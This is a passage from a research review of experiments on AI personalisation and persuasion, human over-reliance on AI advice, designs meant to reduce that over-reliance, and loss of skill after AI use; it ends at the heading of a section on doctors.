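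Some of the facts the chatbot used can be good reasons in an investment decision, such as a person's age, which affects how long they can wait for a return. But the chatbot used these facts to support whichever ranking the researchers had assigned, so participants could not infer from a relevant-sounding argument that the recommendation suited them. A real adviser that learned someone's circumstances before choosing a recommendation could use the same kind of argument to help them.

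Style might matter more than this experiment suggests, because participants noticed style-based personalisation much less than context-based personalisation. They rated the AI's tailoring to their situation 5.57 out of 7 with context-based personalisation and 3.39 without it, while the corresponding ratings for style were 5.23 and 4.72. Style-based personalisation might have had more effect if it had been stronger or if participants had had a longer relationship with the chatbot.

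Other studies of conversational style also show that people are not always more influenced by an AI they like more. Rahman and colleagues describe a charitable-giving experiment by Genç and colleagues in which a chatbot's personality affected how trustworthy and competent it seemed but not how much people gave. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people talked to AI assistants with different personalities and opinions. Participants preferred assistants that shared their opinions and trusted them more. But according to Rahman and colleagues' account of the results, participants changed their minds most after talking to an assistant that disagreed with them.

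### Matching the AI's personality to the user's

To find out whether tailoring makes people perform better, researchers need a task they can score. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026), Ju and Aral had 1,258 people each work with an AI for 40 minutes on ads for a think tank's annual report. Each person chatted with the AI while both edited the text and images. The pairs produced 7,266 ads, and at least three other people rated each one.

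Ju and Aral randomly instructed each AI, a version of GPT-4o, to act high or low on each of the Big Five traits. They then looked for combinations of human and AI traits that went with better or worse ads. There are 25 such combinations. After correction for multiple tests, three clearly affected overall quality, and all three lowered it:

- extraverted people with a conscientious AI
- conscientious people with an agreeable AI
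- neurotic people with a conscientious AI

The chat logs provide little support for Ju and Aral's suggestion that these AIs carried out people's ideas too readily without questioning them. The AIs pushed back in fewer than 1% of messages overall. With conscientious people, agreeable AIs pushed back in about 0.3% of messages and disagreeable ones in about 0.4%.

Extraverted people wrote better text with an extraverted AI, and conscientious people produced better text and images with a conscientious one. The researchers also ran 2,000 of the ads on X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Ads by neurotic people working with a neurotic AI got more clicks than their rated quality would predict. Ju and Aral conclude that people and AIs with different traits work best together, but the person and the AI had the same trait in all three of these pairings.

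This result does not yet provide a working method of personalisation. The researchers did not choose AIs to suit individual participants, and they identified the best pairings only after collecting the data. A fair test would assign AIs by a rule fixed beforehand and compare the results with those from giving everyone the single best personality. The comparison is needed because an extraverted AI improved text on average and a conscientious one made it worse, so giving all users the same personality might bring some of the same gain.

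The instructions also changed the AI's measurable behaviour only slightly, by 0.12 to 0.17 standard deviations for each trait. Ju and Aral expect the exact effects to depend on the model, and GPT-4o is now an old one. They also have a commercial interest in the idea. According to MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), they co-founded Pairium AI, which is developing AI personalisation.

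### Gist and detail during a search

An assistant can affect how much information people look for before making a decision, as well as the decision itself. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) compared gist summaries, which give the essential meaning of what the person has found so far, with verbatim summaries, which keep the specific details.

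In the main experiment, 54 people chose between two options in invented scenarios. Each option had 25 facts, and participants uncovered them one at a time. They started with 120 points, paid 3 for each fact, and earned 50 for choosing the better option. They could also earn bonus points by identifying the most important facts. One group worked alone. The other two could type notes into a chatbot and ask for a summary. One of these groups always got gist summaries, and the other always got verbatim ones.

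The researchers also varied when the important facts appeared. In one scenario, the important facts came first. In another, moderately important facts came early and the most important ones later, so people who stopped early missed the best evidence. In the third, the order was random.

People with the chatbot chose the better option more often, and the benefit was greatest when the order was random. Under random order, gist summaries helped more than verbatim ones. People also felt more confident with gist summaries. An earlier experiment, also with 54 people, found a similar benefit from the chatbot under random order, but no significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of summary.

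The chatbot did not make searching more efficient. People who used it uncovered about nine more facts per scenario, which used up about 28 points. Their accuracy rose by roughly 18 percentage points, which is worth only about 9 points when the prize is 50, though bonus points may have made up some of the difference. Gist summaries also did not reliably help people stop at the right time. About 44% of searches with gist summaries ended within the range the researchers considered best, compared with 42% with verbatim summaries.

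People who used the chatbot also took notes and answered questions about what they still needed to know. The group that worked alone did neither, so either activity might account for some of the benefit. Quan and Chin suggest that a future system could give the gist when information is disorganised and more detail when it follows a clear pattern. The experiments give a reason to try this, but they did not test it because the chatbot never switched between the two.

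### Whether tailoring makes an AI more persuasive

Researchers disagree about how much personal information adds to an AI's power to persuade. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages tailored by ChatGPT were more influential than untailored ones, across seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. In the first two, they asked GPT-3 for pairs of iPhone ads aimed at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone quiet and reserved. Participants rated which ad in each pair was more effective.

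In the first experiment, with 120 people, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted preferred the extraverted ad by an extra 0.40 standard deviations. In the second, with 471 people, the figure was 0.29. The effect shrank from 0.36 to 0.16 for openness and from 0.29 to 0.20 for conscientiousness. Tailoring to agreeableness had no significant effect in either experiment. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky reported a similar result for political ads in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024). People in samples of 440 and 804 found an ad more persuasive when its level of openness was closer to their own.

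*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion more directly than ad ratings do, by measuring opinions before and after a short online debate. Each of the 900 participants debated a social or political question with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a person without it.

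That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it can't show what the information added. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without personal information. The original article reported a significant difference, but the calculation contained an error. In an *Author Correction* published in September, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) give the corrected increase in the odds as 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. Personal information might therefore have more than doubled the odds or made no difference.

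*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study, found that tailoring had a small effect. In the study, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, talking to the AI moved them by about nine points compared with people who had no such conversation. The table shows how much various changes to the AI added to this shift.

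| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, averaged over three methods | 0.43 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in commercial AIs | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Instructing the AI to give facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, in open-source AIs | 2.32 |
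| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |

Personalisation had a positive effect, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, but no personalisation method added more than one point in any experiment. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between them to post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text.

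Factual content mattered much more than personalisation. Across the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tested, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Some strategies that appeal to a person's values or experiences did worse than just telling the AI to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's moral values.

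### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared tailored messages with.

| Study | What the AI used for tailoring | Compared with | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first two experiments | One personality trait | An ad for the opposite personality | Preference for the matching ad on three of four traits |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | GPT-4 without those facts | 48.7% higher odds of agreement, not significant |
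| Hackenburg and colleagues | The person's opinion and reasons, plus nine more facts in some versions | The same kind of AI without this information | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Rahman and colleagues | Circumstances and values | An AI that knew the person's first ranking and reasons | About double the odds of greater movement |

Matz and colleagues' first two experiments compared each ad with one written for the opposite sort of person, so they can't show whether an introvert prefers the quiet ad because it appeals to them or because the loud one puts them off. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), a study of donation appeals, separates these explanations by including both generic appeals and appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person. The wrongly targeted appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its experiments, while correctly targeted appeals did better than generic ones in only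 one. Some of the apparent benefit of matching may therefore be the harm of mismatching, and a system that guesses a user's traits wrongly could do worse than one that doesn't tailor its wording.

The studies also count different things as personalisation. Hackenburg and colleagues' simplest method was to tell the AI the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. Rahman and colleagues gave the equivalent information to every chatbot, including the one they describe as having no personalisation, which still got 26.7% of people to change their rankings. They therefore tested the effect of adding a person's circumstances and values when the AI already knows the person's opinion and reasons.

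Even an AI with no personal data can adapt to someone during a conversation by answering the objections they raise. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than 200-word written messages. Some of that advantage may come from answering each person's particular doubts, though conversations also take longer and contain more information. The 0.43 points measure only the further gain from giving the AI extra information about the person.

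Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model is a behaviour model that predicts, from the conversation so far, which of at least 12 possible replies will change the person's opinion most. The AI then sends that reply. They count this as post-training, but in this report's terms it is a form of adaptive presentation, because the choice depends on what the person has said. Their study therefore doesn't show that adapting to the individual hardly matters.

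Personal facts may also be more persuasive when they are relevant to the decision. A person's income and age bear directly on how they should invest, but are much less relevant to whether pupils should wear uniforms, one of Salvi and colleagues' debate questions. The stock experiment fits this idea but can't confirm it, because it didn't include a decision where the same facts were irrelevant.

On political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues' study deserves the most weight because it was by far the largest and tested personalisation in real conversations. It found only a small gain, although *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025) had suggested that personalisation might add more in conversation than in single messages. The stock experiment gives reason to expect larger effects on personal decisions, but its sample was small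 and only some of its measures showed them.

Newer reviews don't settle the question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, still describes the evidence as divided.

Almost all of these experiments also guaranteed the AI an audience, because participants had agreed to take part. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. If tailoring makes people more willing to start or continue a conversation, such experiments would miss much of its effect.

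### Arguing back less against an AI

A conversation's persuasiveness also depends on how much the person resists. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

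People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino argues that people see little point in trying to persuade an AI, so they have less reason to defend their own view and become more open to the opposing one. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed in advance.

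Salvi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their debates. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with it than those who believed it was human. The researchers did not control what participants believed, so the belief may not have caused the difference. Some participants may have decided their opponent was an AI because its arguments were good. After the researchers adjusted for this belief, GPT-4 with personal information still had 70.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without that information. People's readiness to agree with an AI therefore does not explain most of GPT-4's advantage.

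If people argue less with a chatbot, it could also become worse at adapting to them. The AI can learn from objections what a person cares about or which facts it has missed. If someone does not mention a planned house move because they think the AI will not change its position, the AI may keep recommending an investment that is hard to sell.

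## How presentation leads people to over-rely on AI advice

People who argue less with an AI than with another person may also accept more of its mistakes. How many they accept depends partly on how the AI presents its advice. People can also make worse decisions by rejecting good advice, and the average results of pairing people with AI reflect both kinds of error.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Most of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options, and in those tasks the shortfall was 0.27.

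The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat people working alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. Its AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% without the AI and 69% with it, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. On the birds, they scored 81% without the AI and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

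Someone who accepts every AI recommendation scores exactly as well as the AI, so over-reliance can't explain why a human-AI pair does worse than the AI alone. On the hotel reviews, the pairs scored four points below the AI, so people must have rejected correct advice more often than they corrected wrong advice. Over-reliance does explain why pairs so rarely outperform the AI, and it can make someone do worse than they would have alone.

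A more accurate AI may make over-reliance worse. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) analysed seven clinical cases and described a "dominance trap", in which users lose the habit of correcting an AI that is much more accurate than they are. They also found that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone, even when people are biased towards following the AI, as long as the two tend to make different mistakes.

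In *AutoAnalysis*, a newer synthesis that covers generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors, but an almost entirely new set of studies gave the same overall pattern.

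The first synthesis found that neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference, but in the second, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations (p = 0.002). The explanations may have raised people's scores just by making them follow the AI more often, rather than by helping them judge its advice, because the AI usually performed better than people in decision tasks.

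### Four proposed causes

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews why people over-rely on language models. One cause is shallow processing, in which people with limited time and attention accept an answer without thinking about it. People may also consider checking an answer but decide that it isn't worth the effort. Fluent, confident wording is another cause, since language models often state invented facts as confidently as real ones, sometimes with citations. Finally, people may treat an explanation as a sign of competence and be reassured by it, even if its reasons are bad.

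These causes can operate together, but we should expect different effects from each. If checking the advice takes too much effort, a display that makes checking easier should reduce over-reliance. If people aren't thinking, motivating them to think should help even when the display stays the same. If they take explanations as a sign of competence, adding one should make them accept more advice, whether it is correct or not. If they use the explanation to check the advice, they should accept more correct advice and less incorrect advice.

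Good experimental evidence links over-reliance to the effort of checking the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

Other experiments fit the idea that people take explanations as a sign of competence. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. On the questions it got wrong, participants were wrong 53% of the time without AI, 71% when they saw its verdict, and 77% when they also saw its written reasons. Written reasons increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, with no significant effect on accuracy. Highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's response neither increased over-reliance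 nor reduced under-reliance.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw its explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

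Trust may also affect what people look at. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less (the correlation between trust and evidence use was −0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation doesn't show whether trust came first, but it suggests that an explanation can replace checking.

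There is less evidence about whether wording alone causes over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite experiments in which signs of uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI, so wording probably matters. But fluent models usually give fluent reasons for their advice too, and few experiments vary the style while keeping the content fixed.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

Most experiments on over-reliance make people choose an answer, but in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some had access to AI advice.

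The researchers chose questions that the AI model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong. From the second experiment on, they showed stored answers instead of live ones. In some groups, people earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | AI advice | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
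|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | Automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Automatic | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

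With no money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly across the last three experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They must therefore have given up some answers that they would have got right. They were also much more confident in the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 for people without AI.

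With money at stake, people did a little better. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but they still seldom declined to answer. Judging from the figures for the third experiment, people with AI lost about six cents per question and those without it lost about half a cent, while declining every question would have cost them nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the advice was bad. But nobody told participants that the AI was bad at this kind of question, and their everyday use of AI may reasonably have led them to expect correct answers. The experiments show how much harm unreliable advice can do when people don't recognise it, but they can't show how often people would decline if the AI were usually right, which the researchers say remains untested. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet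 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others.

The experiments also did not distinguish between three possible causes that Marcoccia and colleagues list. People may have trusted the AI, having an answer available may have made it feel easier to commit to one, or the answer's fluency may have hidden their feeling of not knowing.

### Cognitive surrender

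Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, come closer to testing causes. They call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", in which a person hands over a defined part of a task, as with a calculator, and keeps reasoning about the rest.

Their three experiments used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On each question, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification.

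In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77.0 out of 100, against 65.3 for people without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

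The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. People without the chatbot already got 54% of the questions wrong. The drop in accuracy of about 14 points measures the harm better.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They got fewer questions right, but when they consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Lack of time therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason people accept wrong advice.

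In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%). People were better at telling good advice from bad when they had a reason to try, even though the display was the same, which is the best evidence here for shallow processing.

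But participants received the payments and the feedback together. The feedback also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes, so they may have trusted it less and also thought harder. Even these participants followed most of the wrong answers they received.

In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. People who trusted AI more consulted it more and followed its wrong answers more often. A design that makes people think before they consult the AI may therefore do little for those who already expect it to be right.

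### Making everyone think first

Designers can change the presentation for all users so that accepting advice takes some thought. These designs are called cognitive forcing functions, a term from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone. But people tended to trust and like the more effective designs less, and the benefit went mainly to people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking.

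Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with low need for cognition. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Changes to the AI's presentation or to the decision process improved people's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice in seven experiments, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

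Showing advice only on request made little difference in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. With no money at stake, people in the third experiment requested advice on an average of 5.3 of the six film questions. They declined to answer about as rarely as people in the fourth experiment, who saw the advice automatically. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise task, by contrast, people with low need for cognition seldom pressed the help button. The film questions were much harder to answer alone, which may explain the difference. If so, a help button protects people least on questions where they are least likely to spot a mistake in the advice.

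Asking people for their own answer first can make them hold on to it. In Cohen and colleagues' three-stage study, participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, but they were right only about 50% of the time after seeing its answer. Each additional point of initial confidence on a five-point scale was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer. Keeping a confident answer helps when it is right, but these participants had solved only 37% of the puzzles on their own. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it is unclear how much of this under-reliance came from answering first.

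According to *AI Watchdog*, people in one experiment accepted fewer wrong answers when shown part of the AI's solution than when shown no explanation, and fewest when shown the whole solution. This fits the findings on the effort of checking, since a complete solution may be easier to verify than a partial one, which leaves the reader to work out the rest.

Another approach is to show evidence for and against the recommendation, or to explain why the AI chose one option over a plausible alternative. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such contrasts reduced over-reliance. But showing both sides isn't always enough, as Li and colleagues found when they showed people all of GPT-4's analyses of a case at once.

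Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing questions on longer work. They asked 214 people to review AI-written drafts, such as a summary of product reviews, along with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

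The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental load. Combining them with the "what if" questions worked no better than using them alone. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so choosing a design by its ratings would have led to the less effective one. The researchers counted people as over-reliant if their written feedback accepted a faulty plan or draft. Questions about the assumptions behind each step may therefore have helped partly by pointing people to the error.

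All of these designs have drawbacks. In the tutoring experiment, people took about 6 seconds per question with the AI's verdict alone and 11 with written reasons, for no significant gain in accuracy. The designs can also lower accuracy by increasing under-reliance. If an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, a forcing design that raises under-reliance by 5 percentage points has to lower over-reliance by 45 points to keep accuracy the same.

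### Why the best design depends on the task

Cohen and colleagues compared several displays on two very different tasks. In the first, 100 people each attempted ten visual puzzles, either alone or with one of four AI displays. The AI was right on six of the ten. People working alone got 24.6% right, and those with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. No display did significantly better than showing only the AI's answer. People who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, while those who saw the probability of each option corrected 38%, though this difference could be due to chance.

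The second comparison used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Eighty people answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right on six.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted its correct answers | Corrected its mistakes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
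| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations led people to accept more right answers and correct more wrong ones, as would be expected if people used the explanations to check the answers. This may be because readers can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but must first match an explanation of a visual puzzle to the shapes. A display that encourages doubt can reduce accuracy. People who saw the probabilities corrected more mistakes than people who saw only the answer, but they also accepted fewer correct answers, so their accuracy was slightly lower.

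Each group had only 20 people, and the two comparisons used different AI models, so the task may not explain the whole difference. The LSAT comparison also had no unaided group. The explanation group beat the AI's 60%, but the comparison doesn't show whether it also did better than people would have done alone, which complementarity requires.

Still, if these results hold up, no single display would have been best for both tasks, which is an argument for adapting the display to the task. Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate answers to the visual puzzles would have been if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people whose answers they used. They did this calculation after the experiment, so the rule needs testing on new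 participants.

Some evidence also supports adapting the presentation to the person. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), some people started with a wrong answer and then saw the AI suggest the right one with a text explanation. Those with no experience with AI switched 76.7% of the time, compared with 51.1% for those with some. In the tutoring experiment, trained tutors rejected correct advice more often than other participants did, but accepted wrong advice less often.

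In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), Srinivasan and Thomason reasoned that supporting explanations should help most when a user's trust is low, because they can stop the user from dismissing good advice. If the user already trusts the AI, the same explanation may only encourage over-reliance. Adapting the help to the user's trust reduced inappropriate reliance, but most policies that adapt to the person have not yet outperformed those that adapt only to the case.

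### Whether a well-fitted display earns too much trust

Adapting a display to its reader may also increase the over-reliance it is meant to reduce. The display should be easier to follow, but people may take that ease as a sign that the advice is sound and accept more of the AI's mistakes. Shaw and Nave similarly theorize that cognitive surrender is most likely when an answer arrives fluently, confidently and with little friction. They suggest that a less fluent answer can sometimes prompt people to think, but their experiments did not vary fluency.

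No published experiment seems to have tested this objection directly. A direct test would give all participants the same recommendations, some of them wrong, and adapt the display for only some participants. Researchers could then compare how many wrong recommendations each group accepted.

Existing experiments cover only parts of this. In Rahman and colleagues' stock experiment, fitted arguments moved people's rankings further without detectably raising their trust, but no ranking counted as wrong, so the researchers could not measure over-reliance. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues did measure it, but their adaptive systems had information about when the AI was wrong and often hid its advice, so people would have seen few mistakes to accept even if they had trusted the systems too much.

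Whether the objection holds probably depends on what the fitted display makes easier. Counts of patients make a mammogram result easier to work out, so a reader can use them to catch an error. A summary that connects a stock to the reader's retirement plans makes the advice easier to relate to, but no easier to check. The studies on the effort of checking suggest that displays like the patient counts would reduce over-reliance, but give no reason to expect this of displays like the stock summary. Forcing designs might protect people from the second kind of display in conversation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that no known study has tested them against manipulative design in chatbot conversations that last several turns.

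## Effects on people's own skill and judgement over time

An AI that improves someone's decisions today may leave them less able to decide without it later. They may lose skill at the task, such as finding polyps or solving equations. They may lose the ability to tell when the AI is wrong. Or they may lose the habit of forming their own view of what matters, such as whether they care more about a safe return or an early retirement. Each loss can happen without the others. For example, a doctor who has become worse at finding polyps may still recognise the software's false alarms, and an investor who is excellent at arithmetic may have stopped considering what they want the money for.

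People usually do worse when they lose access to a helpful tool, which shows only that the tool was helping. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) separates this immediate effect from the effect of earlier AI use on later unaided performance. Suppose someone scores 60% before using an AI, 80% with it, and 60% without it afterwards. They have not lost skill; only a final score below 60% would suggest that. But if a similar person who practised alone now scores 70%, the AI user has missed 10 points of learning. Most experiments compare AI users with people who practised alone, so they mainly detect missed learning.

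### Skill at the task

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without laptops, books or notes. During practice, one group used only textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions in its instructions but gave students hints instead of answers.

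During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor gave hints and had the solutions, and the experiment can't show which of these differences protected learning.

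Wrong answers from the AI are unlikely to be the whole explanation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with an AI that had the correct solutions. In three randomised experiments, US adults worked on fractions or reading questions for 10 to 15 minutes, with or without GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. Participants could skip problems, and there was no penalty for skipping or answering wrongly.

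| Experiment (people analysed) | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first (305) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 6 points and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

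In that experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for those who never had the AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the groups.

Some studies find neither harm nor benefit. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people playing a board game held an average of 27.3 discs out of 64 with AI help and 21.5 without it, but those who had received help had no reliable advantage in later unaided rounds. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants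 chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

Evidence over longer periods comes mostly from records of ordinary use. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study by Sina Rismanchian and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill, who analysed millions of answers on an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which students can't easily outsource. After ChatGPT appeared, students got more word problems right when practising unsupervised. But in supervised placement tests, their accuracy on word problems fell from about 80% to 60%, while accuracy on graphing problems did not decline. The researchers could not see whether students were using AI, but inferred it from this pattern because a general decline in mathematics should have affected both kinds of problem.

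### Doctors who already had the skill

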